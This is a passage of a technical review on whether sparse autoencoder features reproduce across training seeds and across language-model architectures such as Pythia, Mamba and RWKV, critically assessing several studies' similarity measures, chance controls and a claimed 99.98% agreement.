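Agreement should be easiest between two dictionaries trained on the same activations of the same model, with only the seed changed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two such dictionaries for the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 features and trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose paired the features one to one, once by the cosine similarity of their encoder vectors and once by that of their decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each, and only 42% of features met this standard.

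Dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds shared 30% of their features. Even with nine Pythia dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features look interpretable. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatically generated explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it fires. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and fired on fragments inside longer words. So a clearly interpretable transformer feature with no match in Mamba is weak evidence that Mamba lacks the concept, because a second dictionary for the same transformer might have missed the feature too.

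Later studies report that between almost none and about three quarters of features recur across seeds. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders with three seeds on Pythia-70m. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used 96 seeds on GPT-2 and fewer on other models.

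| Study | Activations | Features | What counts as recurring | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, feed-forward layer | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder cosine of at least 0.7, same partner | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feed-forward layer | 131,072 | Same rule | 30% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, residual stream, 64 active features per token | 8,192 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in both other seeds | 64% |
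| Lim and colleagues | Same, 256 active features per token | 8,192 | Same rule | 3% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7, averaged over 95 other seeds | About 75% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B, residual stream, layer 18 | 16,384 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of other seeds | 68% |

Some of this spread comes from different definitions of agreement. On GPT-2, the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but only about half of the features reappeared in nearly all of them. The autoencoder's settings matter at least as much. Raising the number of active features per token lowers agreement in all three studies, and the drop to 3% on Pythia-70m happened in dictionaries where only 21% of features fired often enough to analyze. Even among those, only about 16% were stable. Paulo and Belrose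 also found less agreement in larger dictionaries and more after longer training. On GPT-2, however, the share of features that almost never reappear leveled off near 8%, even after 10 billion tokens of training.

The studies disagree about which type of autoencoder is most consistent. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of features were stable with an L1 penalty, against 52% with TopK at similar sparsity, although the L1 dictionary explained less of the variance (0.83 against 0.89). Paulo and Belrose also found L1 dictionaries more stable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found TopK more consistent on Pythia-160M, with an average cosine of 0.80 between matched features. They tuned each type for consistency and averaged over every feature. Many features in their L1 dictionaries rarely fired,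 which lowered the L1 average, so the findings may conflict less than they seem to.

That average of 0.80 can't be compared directly with the 42%, which is a share of features. But about 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, which suggests much better agreement than Paulo and Belrose found. The dictionaries were half the size, and the test ignored the encoder.

### Why seeds disagree, and how much it matters

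Rare features are the least reproducible. In the TopK dictionaries of Song and colleagues, features that fired about once per million tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their matches, while the most frequent ones reached 0.96. A rare feature contributes little to the reconstruction error, so training only weakly constrains which version of it is learned.

Gerasimov and colleagues propose a second cause. If several of a model's true features lie in the same small subspace, many different sets of directions can reconstruct that subspace about equally well, and the seed determines which set the autoencoder learns. They tested this on synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run.

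The evidence that this happens in GPT-2 is decent but less clear. A classifier trained to recognize one seed's unstable features from their directions worked about as well on another seed's, so these features occupy similar regions. But the unstable features had an effective dimension of roughly 60% of the residual stream's width, and two subspaces that large would overlap a lot by chance.

Features that vary between seeds also have less effect on the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted features from the reconstruction and measured how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token. Deleting unstable features worsened predictions less than deleting stable ones, even when they deleted four times as many unstable features. Counting every feature equally therefore overstates how much two dictionaries differ in practice.

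Comparisons across architectures use activations rather than cosines. Lim and colleagues checked how the two relate for their stable features. The median correlation between a feature's activations and those of its partner in another seed was 0.90, while second-best matches had a median of at most 0.03. So even good matches within one model fall somewhat short of a correlation of 1. Similar directions also don't guarantee similar effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which used the vision model DINOv2, recommends reporting how many matched pairs also pass a test of their effect on the model's output.

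These results probably overstate the agreement to expect between two separately trained transformers. The language-model studies vary the autoencoder's seed but keep the underlying model fixed. Within each study, the dictionaries also saw the data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues think makes matching easier. Training two models from different seeds would add further differences.

### Agreement between different transformers

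Lan and colleagues compared dictionaries across transformers, and their results are often cited as evidence for universality. They list eight comparisons, but one uses a Pythia-70m with random weights as a baseline, and another is within a single small model. Two more compare a Gemma model with its instruction-tuned version, and one compares two releases of Llama 3 8B. The other three compare clearly separate models, but always from the same developer: Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m, Gemma-1-2B with Gemma-2-2B, and Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B.

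Their strongest result among these is for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Between layer 11 of the smaller model and layer 21 of the larger one, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004.

These scores cover only a minority of the features. Lan and colleagues also removed pairs with a correlation below 0.1, and after all the filtering they typically kept about 20% of pairs, with a range of roughly 10% to 30%. For layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m, for example, 8,170 of 32,768 features passed the token filters, and 4,796 of those also passed the one-to-one rule.

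The filters can have a large effect. When Lan and colleagues compared two seeds of a one-layer model trained on children's stories, SVCCA rose from 0.73 to 0.94 after they removed feature pairs that fire on periods and padding. Removing pairs for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73. They suggest that a feature firing on an exclamation mark may be tracking something earlier in the sentence, so two such features can correlate without meaning the same thing. That is plausible, but it means the filter removes the pairs for which matching by activation works worst.

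So the scores cover only features that match well and respond to recognizable words, and the 20% isn't an estimate of the share of features that are universal. The filter would remove a comma feature that matches perfectly. It would also remove two narrow features in one model that both correspond to a broader feature in the other.

### Why SVCCA can be high when RSA is low

SVCCA's freedom to stretch the spaces can produce a gap like the one between 0.70 and 0.195. Take four features at the corners of a rectangle. In model A the rectangle is 1 wide and 2 tall, and in model B it is 4 wide and 2 tall. A linear map turns one rectangle into the other exactly, so SVCCA is 1. But the distances no longer have the same order:

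| Distance between | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Corners side by side (2 pairs) | 1 | 4 |
| Corners one above the other (2 pairs) | 2 | 2 |
| Opposite corners (2 pairs) | 2.24 | 4.47 |

The rank correlation of these distances, which is what RSA measures, is only 0.5.

High dimensions make things worse for RSA. If decoder vectors have length 1, the distance between two features is

$$\|x_i - x_j\| = \sqrt{2 - 2\, x_i \cdot x_j}$$

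Most pairs of features are nearly perpendicular, so most distances are close to $\sqrt{2}$. A few thousand features have millions of such distances, and small errors in the vectors easily change their order. SVCCA avoids this by keeping only the directions with the most variance, so it also ignores disagreement in the rest.

An RSA of 0.195 is therefore less damning than it looks. Lan and colleagues got only 0.25 when they compared Gemma-1-2B with its own instruction-tuned version, for which SVCCA was 0.84. If two such closely related models score 0.25, the measure probably can't go much higher with separately trained dictionaries. (The layers and models differ, so this is a rough guide.)

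Smaller groups of related features can do better. Lan and colleagues picked out features whose top tokens include words from a list, such as emotions or countries, and compared each group across models. Between the two Pythia layers above:

| Concept | Features | SVCCA | SVCCA, shuffled pairs | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
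| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

Every group scores higher than its shuffled version, although the difference is not significant at the 0.05 level for country features in the two 2B Gemma models (0.39 against 0.17, p = 0.07). Shuffled scores rise as groups get smaller, so the gap between the scores for emotions (0.83) and time (0.59) overstates the difference in agreement.

It's also unclear how much these groups reflect concepts. The 24 emotion features in Pythia-70m cover 13 words, with four features for "free" and four for "pain". If features for the same word sit close together in both models, that alone would produce a good score, even if neither model places joy near love.

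A bigger problem with reading 0.70 as high is that similarity varies widely even between dictionaries trained on the same model. When Lan and colleagues trained two dictionaries from different seeds, the average similarity was 0.94 for the one-layer story model but only 0.376 at matching layers of Pythia-70m. Two dictionaries for Pythia-70m were thus less similar than the 0.70 found between different models, probably because those dictionaries were trained on only 100 million tokens, about 1% of what EleutherAI's public ones used. Lan and colleagues give no seed control for the Gemma dictionaries, so it isn't known whether 0.70 is close to the most that could be expected there.

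### What chance alone produces

The Gemma result easily passes the usual chance control, shuffling the pairs. For cosine similarity, Lim and colleagues instead rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other dictionary. No feature then had a match above 0.7.

Neither control accounts for the effect of searching thousands of candidates for the best correlation. Lan and colleagues computed the Pythia correlations on 30,000 tokens. Suppose a feature fires on three of those tokens, and 10,000 features in the other dictionary each fire on three tokens at random. The chance that any one of them shares a token with the first feature is about $3 \times 3 / 30{,}000$, or 0.0003, so about three of the 10,000 will. Each of these has a correlation of about 1/3 with the first feature, well above the cut-off of 0.1.

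Many features are this rare. In the Pythia-160M dictionary of Song and colleagues, about 10,000 of the 16,000 features fired between 54 and 1,200 times per million tokens, or about 2 to 36 times in 30,000 tokens. False matches of this kind probably lower SVCCA and RSA because they add noise to the geometry, but would inflate any estimate of how many features have a match. The remedy is to use more text.

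### Dictionaries for untrained transformers

Shuffling also can't show whether two features match because the models learned the same thing or because they received the same text. One control is to train dictionaries on networks that haven't learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of their networks had the original weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including the embeddings or leaving them as trained.

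They then had a language model write an explanation for each of 100 features per dictionary, and tested whether the explanation predicts where the feature fires. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while in the smallest models the random networks scored noticeably lower. As a further control, they fed the trained model a fresh random vector at every position instead of the token's embedding, and scores fell to near chance.

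That last result suggests why features can look meaningful in an untrained network. Its residual stream still includes each token's embedding, a random vector that stays the same every time the token appears. A dictionary can therefore learn a feature for "Paris" that fires whenever that token appears. The random layers don't destroy this structure. If the input is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying by a random matrix gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which has the same sparse coefficients but different directions.

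A second untrained network, with different random weights and perhaps a different architecture, may also have a dictionary feature for "Paris". If the two networks share a tokenizer, both features fire on exactly the same tokens. Their correlation and Jaccard similarity are then close to 1, even though neither network has learned anything about Paris.

Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, at every depth. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. The pairs that Wang and colleagues found with correlations near 1 were also mostly features for individual tokens, so the highest correlations in a cross-architecture study may be the least informative about learning.

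Evidence conflicts on how many such matches untrained networks produce. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries from several seeds on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that few features reappeared across seeds, even though the features' explanations could still score well. One possible reason is that GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and each dictionary had only 16,384 features, so each seed had to leave out or group different tokens. Stability across seeds is worth reporting because it distinguished trained from random networks when interpretability scores did not.

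Lan and colleagues also ran a baseline that compared a normal Pythia-70m with one whose weights they had randomized, apart from the embeddings. SVCCA and RSA scores were very low, and only 1% of pairs passed the filters. They conclude that their method detects something the models learned. The low SVCCA and RSA scores support this, especially since the intact embeddings should have raised them.

The 1% is weaker evidence. These dictionaries were also trained on only 100 million tokens, and with similar dictionaries for normal models, Lan and colleagues kept just 2% to 4% of pairs. The 1% should therefore be compared with that 2% to 4%, not with the 20% in their main results. They also don't report the correlations before filtering, where matches due to token identity would show up. Since one of the two networks was trained, the experiment doesn't measure how well two untrained networks would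 match.

### What a fair comparison needs

With both yardsticks in hand, one can place a cross-architecture result on a scale from chance to the best that could be expected:

$$s = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{\text{same architecture} - \text{chance}}$$

Suppose the average best correlation is 0.60 between two architectures and 0.70 between two seeds of one architecture. If untrained networks score 0.20, $s$ is 0.8, so the architectures show 80% of the above-baseline agreement found between seeds. If untrained networks score 0.50, the same 0.60 gives an $s$ of only 0.5.

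For $s$ to say anything about architecture, nothing else should differ:

- Both models should have learned from the same text, and so should both dictionaries. When Lan and colleagues compared their own Pythia-70m dictionaries with EleutherAI's, which used a different dataset and far more of it, they found almost no similarity at two of the layers, although the model was the same.
- Both models should use the same tokenizer. Otherwise features for individual tokens may fail to match for reasons that have nothing to do with architecture.
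- The dictionaries should be of the same type, with equal numbers of features, active features per token and training tokens. They should also explain similar shares of the variance. Changing only the number of active features moved agreement on Pythia-70m from 64% to 3%, which could hide almost any effect of architecture.
- The seed control should include a second model of the same architecture trained from another seed, as Wang and colleagues' study does, as well as a second dictionary for the same model. The first shows how much separately trained models differ anyway, and the second shows how much of that is due to the autoencoder.
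- The chance control should include untrained versions of both architectures, with random embeddings, as well as shuffled pairs. It should use the same amount of text, the same number of candidates and the same filters as the main comparison, since each of these changes the score that chance can produce.

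## Do Mamba and RWKV learn the same features as a transformer?

Mamba appears to learn most of the features that a transformer of similar size learns, but the evidence for RWKV is weaker. Wang and colleagues found that a small transformer's features match Mamba's almost as closely as they match those of a second transformer trained from a different seed. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) reports near-total agreement between Mamba and a transformer, but unrelated features could produce the same scores if they fired on a large share of tokens.

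### How closely Pythia's features match Mamba's

The two main models in Wang and colleagues' study, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, suit the comparison well. Both were trained on the Pile, a large public text dataset, with the same tokenizer, and both have a 768-dimensional residual stream. Pythia has 30 million more parameters because it stores its input and output token embeddings separately.

Wang and colleagues trained 12 dictionaries for Pythia and 24 for Mamba, all with an L1 penalty. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the most correlated feature and recorded the correlation. As controls, they repeated the search on a second Pythia trained from another seed and on a second set of dictionaries for the original Pythia.

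The average correlations differ between the two published versions because Wang and colleagues changed the text they used. The 2024 preprint used OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and reported averages of 0.74 with Mamba, 0.76 with the second Pythia and 0.81 with the second set of dictionaries. The 2025 conference version used SlimPajama, a broader mix of text, and reported 0.681, 0.725 and 0.806. Its appendix repeats the OpenWebText averages, so the new figures are not a correction of the old ones.

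These averages give a rough idea of where the disagreement comes from. On SlimPajama, even a second set of dictionaries for the same Pythia falls 0.194 short of a perfect correlation, which must be due to dictionary training and the measure itself. Using a second Pythia adds 0.081 to the shortfall, and using Mamba instead adds another 0.044. Architecture therefore accounts for about 14% of the total shortfall of 0.319. On OpenWebText it accounts for only 0.02, or about 8%. Most of the disagreement between Pythia's features and Mamba's would probably remain if Mamba were replaced with another Pythia.

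Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with other text, other dictionaries and larger models. In the table below, the last two columns are differences between the averages:

| Setting | Mamba | Second Pythia | Second dictionaries | Cost of a new seed | Cost of architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlimPajama (main result) | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 | 0.081 | 0.044 |
| OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
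| Code from GitHub | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 | 0.024 | 0.037 |
| L1 penalty halved | 0.673 | 0.717 | 0.800 | 0.083 | 0.044 |
| L1 penalty doubled | 0.720 | 0.766 | 0.833 | 0.067 | 0.046 |
| Dictionaries twice as large | 0.701 | 0.733 | 0.795 | 0.062 | 0.032 |
| TopK dictionaries | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.726 | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.878 | 0.031 | 0.055 |

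Changing the architecture lowers feature similarity by 0.02 to 0.055 in every setting, so the main finding doesn't depend on one way of training dictionaries. But the drop is largest for the largest models, where it also exceeds the drop from changing the seed. One pair of large models can't establish a trend, and the second transformer at that size was Pythia-2.8B-v0, an earlier release that may differ in more than its seed. Still, these results don't suggest that the gap between architectures closes with scale. Changing the architecture also lowers similarity more than changing the seed on code, although the 0.806 in that row is identical to the SlimPajama figure and could be a copying error.

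All of these averages are far above what a random dictionary produces. Wang and colleagues matched Pythia's features with those of a random-weight dictionary with the same number of features and sparsity as Mamba's. From 16 repeats, they estimated that the average correlation would exceed 0.196 less than 1% of the time. With the real Mamba dictionaries, more than 55% of Pythia's features had a correlation above 0.7, and more than 25% had one above 0.95 (over 30% on OpenWebText).

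Individual neurons matched much less well. Wang and colleagues compared Pythia's feed-forward neurons with the closest equivalent in Mamba and found an average similarity of 0.291, with fewer than 15% above 0.4. This average is still above the random baseline of 0.078, so the neurons are weakly similar.

### Does the search favor Mamba?

The search through Mamba has twice as many candidates as the search through the second Pythia, but this hardly affects purely random matches. If chance correlations were normally distributed, doubling a pool of about 300,000 candidates would raise the expected maximum correlation by about 3%, which would raise a baseline near 0.2 by less than 0.01.

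The larger pool could help more with real matches. Each dictionary is a separate chance to learn a given feature, and the second-dictionary control shows that dictionaries often learn a feature only partly. A feature that persists through half of each model has 12 chances to be learned in Mamba but only 6 in Pythia, and the best of 12 will tend to be a closer match than the best of 6. The true effect of architecture could therefore be larger than 0.044. Restricting the search to every second Mamba layer would remove this advantage, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a test.

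Wang and colleagues also report the reverse search, starting from Mamba's features and looking for matches in Pythia. The average rises from 0.68 to 0.74, even with half as many candidates. They attribute this to Mamba having a larger proportion of simple, low-level features, which tend to match well. If they are right, changing the mix of features alone moves the average by 0.06, which is more than the estimated drop due to the difference in architecture.

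The mix also makes the 0.74 hard to interpret. It is higher than the scores between the two Pythias (0.72 in one direction and 0.71 in the other), but this doesn't mean that Mamba is more like Pythia than a second Pythia is. The study doesn't include the right control, which would be a second Mamba trained from another seed.

Differences in dictionary quality could also skew the estimate. Wang and colleagues don't report the number of active features per token or the explained variance for either model's dictionaries. If Mamba's dictionaries were somewhat worse than Pythia's, some of the 0.044 would reflect that rather than the architecture. So the estimate could be too high or too low, and "a few hundredths" is about as precise as the data allow.

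### Simple features match best

The average correlation of 0.681 combines near-perfect matches, mostly between features for individual tokens, with many moderate ones. If a quarter of Pythia's features have an average correlation of about 0.97, the rest must average about 0.58. Correlations also fall with depth, from the highest in Pythia's first three layers to the lowest in its last three.

Since dictionaries for untrained networks also contain features for individual tokens, as Heap and colleagues found, the near-perfect matches say little about what the models have learned. The random baseline doesn't test for this, because it uses a random dictionary rather than one trained on an untrained Mamba. The difference could matter. With 0.196 as the chance level, Mamba achieves

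$$\frac{0.681 - 0.196}{0.725 - 0.196} \approx 0.92$$

of the above-chance agreement between two Pythias. If untrained networks averaged 0.5, the same calculation would give 0.80.

To study the rest of the range, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of Pythia's features from the ten examples that activated each most strongly. The scale runs from simple features that fire on a single token to complex ones that fire in varied contexts with a common theme. Simpler features tended to correlate more strongly with both Mamba and the second Pythia.

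Wang and colleagues attribute the moderate correlations of complex features, mostly between 0.3 and 0.8, to differences in how strongly the features fire, not in their themes. But their examples show that a moderate correlation can also reflect a difference in what the features detect. GPT-4o described one Pythia feature as the word "in" when it indicates location, and its match in Mamba as "in" when it indicates either time or location. In "a drive-by shooting in Nevada in 1996", the Pythia feature should fire only on the first "in", and the Mamba feature on both. Mamba may have a single feature for what Pythia represents with two, or the dictionaries may have split the concept differently.

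Pythia features whose correlation with Mamba's features is below 0.2 are mostly uninterpretable. The researchers inspected many of them and found that they usually fired on text with no clear pattern. GPT-4o's ratings of whether each feature had a consistent meaning also changed sharply at about 0.2. This threshold is close to the random baseline, so these features match Mamba's about as well as they would match a random dictionary's. Many are probably noise from training the dictionary, in which case their failure to match isn't evidence that Mamba lacks something Pythia learned.

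GPT-4o's ratings are a fairly weak basis for these conclusions. They explained only 29% of the variation in human experts' ratings of complexity, based on 64 features, and 17% for consistency of meaning, based on 32 features. Rating errors would normally weaken a trend rather than create one, so the link between simplicity and correlation is probably real. But GPT-4o's ratings may also reflect something else about a feature, such as how often it fires.

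Simple features also aren't always the most reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the GPT-2 features that don't reappear when the dictionary is retrained with a different seed mostly respond to the surface form of text, such as capitalization or a string of letters. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the automatic explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% of the explanations for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones.

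The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A feature for a whole token is different from one for a fragment that occurs in many tokens, and the stable features in GPT-2 include many for single words. Wang and colleagues' control also fits Gerasimov and colleagues' result. Between the two sets of dictionaries for the same Pythia, the simplest features had a lower average correlation than those rated one step more complex. So complexity only partly explains why some features match poorly.

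### Subtracting the seed control

A moderate correlation with Mamba could mean that a feature is complex, that the dictionaries captured it imperfectly, or that Mamba represents the concept differently. To isolate the last possibility, Wang and colleagues subtract each feature's correlation with the second Pythia from its correlation with Mamba:

$$\delta_i = \rho_i^{\,\text{Pythia} \to \text{Mamba}} - \rho_i^{\,\text{Pythia} \to \text{Pythia}'}$$

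For example, a complex feature might score 0.55 with Mamba and 0.57 with the second Pythia. Its $\delta$ is −0.02, so architecture explains little of its modest score. If a feature scores 0.55 with Mamba and 0.90 with the second Pythia, its $\delta$ is −0.35, and Mamba may lack the feature or represent it differently.

On SlimPajama, 90% of Pythia's features have a $\delta$ between −0.23 and 0.07 (−0.22 and 0.14 in the preprint), and more than 60% have a $\delta$ within 0.05 of zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that the features in this second group are consistently present in both architectures.

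That conclusion is too strong, since $\delta$ is near zero whenever the two scores are similar, even if both are low. A feature that scores 0.15 with both models has a $\delta$ of zero, although neither model contains a match for it. Features for individual tokens also have a $\delta$ near zero because they score close to 1 with both models, and they might score that high even if the models were untrained. The 60% therefore includes some features that neither of the other models has and some whose high scores are weak evidence of learning.

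The features with the most negative values are more informative. If the 90% range leaves out 5% at each end, about 14,700 of Pythia's 294,912 features match the second Pythia better than Mamba by more than 0.23. Some of these gaps must be due to chance, since dictionary training is noisy and scores would also vary between any two Pythias. But chance alone should raise about as many scores as it lowers, and on SlimPajama the range extends three times as far below zero as above it. Either the architecture or a difference in dictionary quality seems to have a large effect on a minority of features. Comparing the second Pythia with a third would show how wide the range is with the same architecture, but the study has only two.

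Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that was specific to one architecture. They attribute this to their measure, because a feature that truly differs between the models can have the same correlation as a complex feature that both models share. Their result is therefore only weak evidence that no architecture-specific features exist. The roughly 14,700 features with the lowest $\delta$ would be a natural place to look for them, for instance by testing whether Mamba's activations contain each feature's concept in some other form.

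### Matching features appear at similar depths

A feature in layer $l$ of Pythia most often has its best match near layer $2l$ of Mamba, which has twice as many layers. The search treats all of Mamba's layers alike, so it doesn't favor this pattern. Matches based only on which token is present would probably spread across more layers, because a token's embedding stays in the residual stream and can support a feature at many depths. The depth pattern is therefore some of the better evidence that the two models have learned something in common.

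The correspondence isn't exact. Pythia's final layer departs from the pattern, and Wang and colleagues think a poor dictionary for that layer may be the cause. In the reverse search, Mamba's first five layers mostly match Pythia's first two, and its first seven match Pythia's first three. In each case, that is one more Mamba layer than proportional scaling would give, so Mamba seems to use slightly more of its depth for simple features. Wang and colleagues see the depth result as support for the conjecture that different language models are stretched versions of a common structure, but one pair of models this small isn't enough to establish it.

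### RWKV matches less well

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with RWKV-169M. The table gives the average maximum correlation for each direction of search:

| Features taken from | Matched in Pythia | Matched in Mamba | Matched in RWKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.72 (second seed) | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.74 | | 0.71 |
| RWKV | 0.49 | 0.55 | |

Comparing Pythia's features with RWKV's instead of a second Pythia's lowers the average by about 0.11, more than twice the drop for Mamba. The estimate that a different architecture lowers the average by only a few hundredths therefore applies to Mamba, not to recurrent models in general. All the averages are still well above 0.2, so RWKV clearly shares many features with both Pythia and Mamba.

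RWKV's features match poorly with those of every model they are compared with, while the other models' features find better matches in RWKV. This could mean that RWKV learned most of what the others learned, plus many features of its own. But poor RWKV dictionaries would produce the same pattern, because noisy features match nothing. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues suggest that dictionary training or some unknown factor may explain the lower scores, and they decline to claim that Mamba is closer to a transformer than RWKV is.

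A second set of RWKV dictionaries could help settle this. If its features matched the first set's with an average score of around 0.8, as Pythia's do, the low scores would more likely reflect RWKV itself. If the average were around 0.5, the dictionaries would be the cause.

In the table, RWKV's features have better matches in Mamba than in Pythia (0.55 against 0.49), and Mamba's features have better matches in RWKV than Pythia's do (0.71 against 0.61). This could mean that the two recurrent models have more in common with each other than with the transformer. But Mamba has twice as many layers to search as Pythia, which could explain the first difference, and a larger share of simple features, which could explain the second.

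### A claim of 99.98% agreement

Nagaraj and colleagues published their comparison of Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m in September 2026. They ran both models on 10 million tokens of English Wikipedia and took activations from the middle of each model, after block 12 of 24 in Mamba and block 3 of 6 in Pythia (counting from zero). For Pythia they used a public dictionary of 32,768 features. They found no suitable dictionary for Mamba, so they trained one with 12,288 features and an L1 penalty.

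They recorded only whether each feature was active on each token, not how strongly. For every Mamba feature, they found the Pythia feature with the highest Jaccard similarity. They call a Mamba feature aligned if that similarity is above 0.35, and 12,285 of the 12,288 features (99.98%) met this threshold. They conclude that the two architectures have almost identical features and differ only in how they handle formatting and document structure.

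The similarities themselves are low, and the highest for any of the 12,288 features is 0.41. If two features fire equally often, a Jaccard similarity of $J$ means that each fires on a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of the other's tokens. The best pair would therefore overlap on about 58% of each feature's tokens, and a pair at the 0.35 threshold on about 52%. The low maximum is also hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' results, because Mamba and Pythia have the same tokenizer, so two features for the same common token should have a similarity close to 1.

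The 99.98% figure depends on the threshold, which Nagaraj and colleagues chose after seeing that the similarities ranged from 0.234 to 0.412. With a threshold of 0.42, they would have reported no agreement. They acknowledge that their categories only describe the observed data and that they have no estimate of the similarity expected by chance. They propose sampling random pairs of features in future work, but a fair control would also have to take the best of 32,768 candidates for each feature, as their search did.

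The most striking aspect of the result is how narrow the range is. Nearly every feature's best match has a similarity between 0.35 and 0.41. With ordinary sparse features, one would expect the scores to vary widely, from near 1 for common tokens to near 0 for features without a counterpart. But features that fire on a large share of all tokens would produce a narrow range even if they had nothing to do with each other. The formula for two features that fire independently gives:

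| Tokens on which the first feature fires | Tokens on which the second fires | Expected Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44% | 0.44% | 0.002 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.05 |
| 52% | 52% | 0.35 |
| 58% | 58% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 41% | 0.35 |
| 100% | 41% | 0.41 |

The first row uses the average density of stable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries. The last two rows show that a single Pythia feature could account for the entire range. If it fired on 41% of tokens, every Mamba feature that fired on 70% to 100% of tokens would have a similarity of 0.35 to 0.41 with it by chance.

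A Pythia feature that dense would not be unusual. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and note that dictionaries typically contain a substantial fraction of features that fire on 10% to 50%. Many other Pythia features are probably much sparser. Neuronpedia, an online catalog of dictionary features, lists one from the same family of Pythia dictionaries, at a neighboring layer, that fires on 4.5% of tokens, and another, one layer earlier still, that fires on 0.15%. But the search always picks the best match, so a few dense features would be enough.

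Nearly all of the Mamba dictionary's features would have to fire on at least 35% of tokens, because the chance similarity of two independent features can't exceed the density of either one. More than 4,000 features would then be active on an average token, in a residual stream of only 768 dimensions. The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active features per token. The Mamba dictionary would not be sparse in any useful sense, but an L1 penalty that was too weak could produce one like it.

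This explanation is an inference from the published similarities. Nagaraj and colleagues don't report the activation densities, number of active features per token or explained variance needed to check it. A high number of active features per token would support the explanation, as would finding that the 12,285 aligned features match only a handful of different features in Pythia. Until someone checks, the study shouldn't count as independent confirmation of Wang and colleagues' result.

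### The three exceptions

Nagaraj and colleagues base their conclusions about architectural differences on the three Mamba features that fell below the threshold. One, with a similarity of 0.34, fires most strongly on the "External links" headings near the end of Wikipedia articles. Another, with the lowest similarity of all at 0.23, fires on the slashes in web addresses. They suggest that Mamba needs such features to reset its state at structural boundaries because it has no attention to track position.

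They didn't test this idea, for example by removing the features or examining Mamba's state before and after they fire. A feature for web addresses also has no obvious connection with document boundaries. Transformers have features for structure too. Sun and colleagues found some in Gemma 2 2B that track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text, so finding similar features in Mamba is not evidence that they make up for its lack of attention.

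The third exception, with a similarity of 0.32, fires on times in tables, slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and a run of capital letters in a Spanish film title. The three strongest examples for its Pythia match are all line breaks after a time in a table. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to combine unrelated formatting patterns in one feature, whereas Pythia can keep them separate. They describe this as a hypothesis based on a single pair.

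Dictionary size is at least as likely an explanation. The Mamba dictionary has 16 features for each dimension of the residual stream, while the Pythia dictionary has 64. A smaller dictionary has to combine more patterns in each feature, whatever the architecture. Nagaraj and colleagues recognize the problem but argue that too small a dictionary would have combined patterns at random, whereas the combined patterns all involve formatting. This isn't convincing, because smaller dictionaries tend to merge related features first.

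If the density explanation is right, the three exceptions may be among the best matches in the study. A feature that fires only on slashes in web addresses would be rare, so a similarity of 0.23 would be strong evidence that Pythia has a related feature. Training a dictionary for each model with the same number of features and the same number active per token would test both the density explanation and the idea that Mamba combines formatting patterns.

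## Do state-space models use matching features in the same way?

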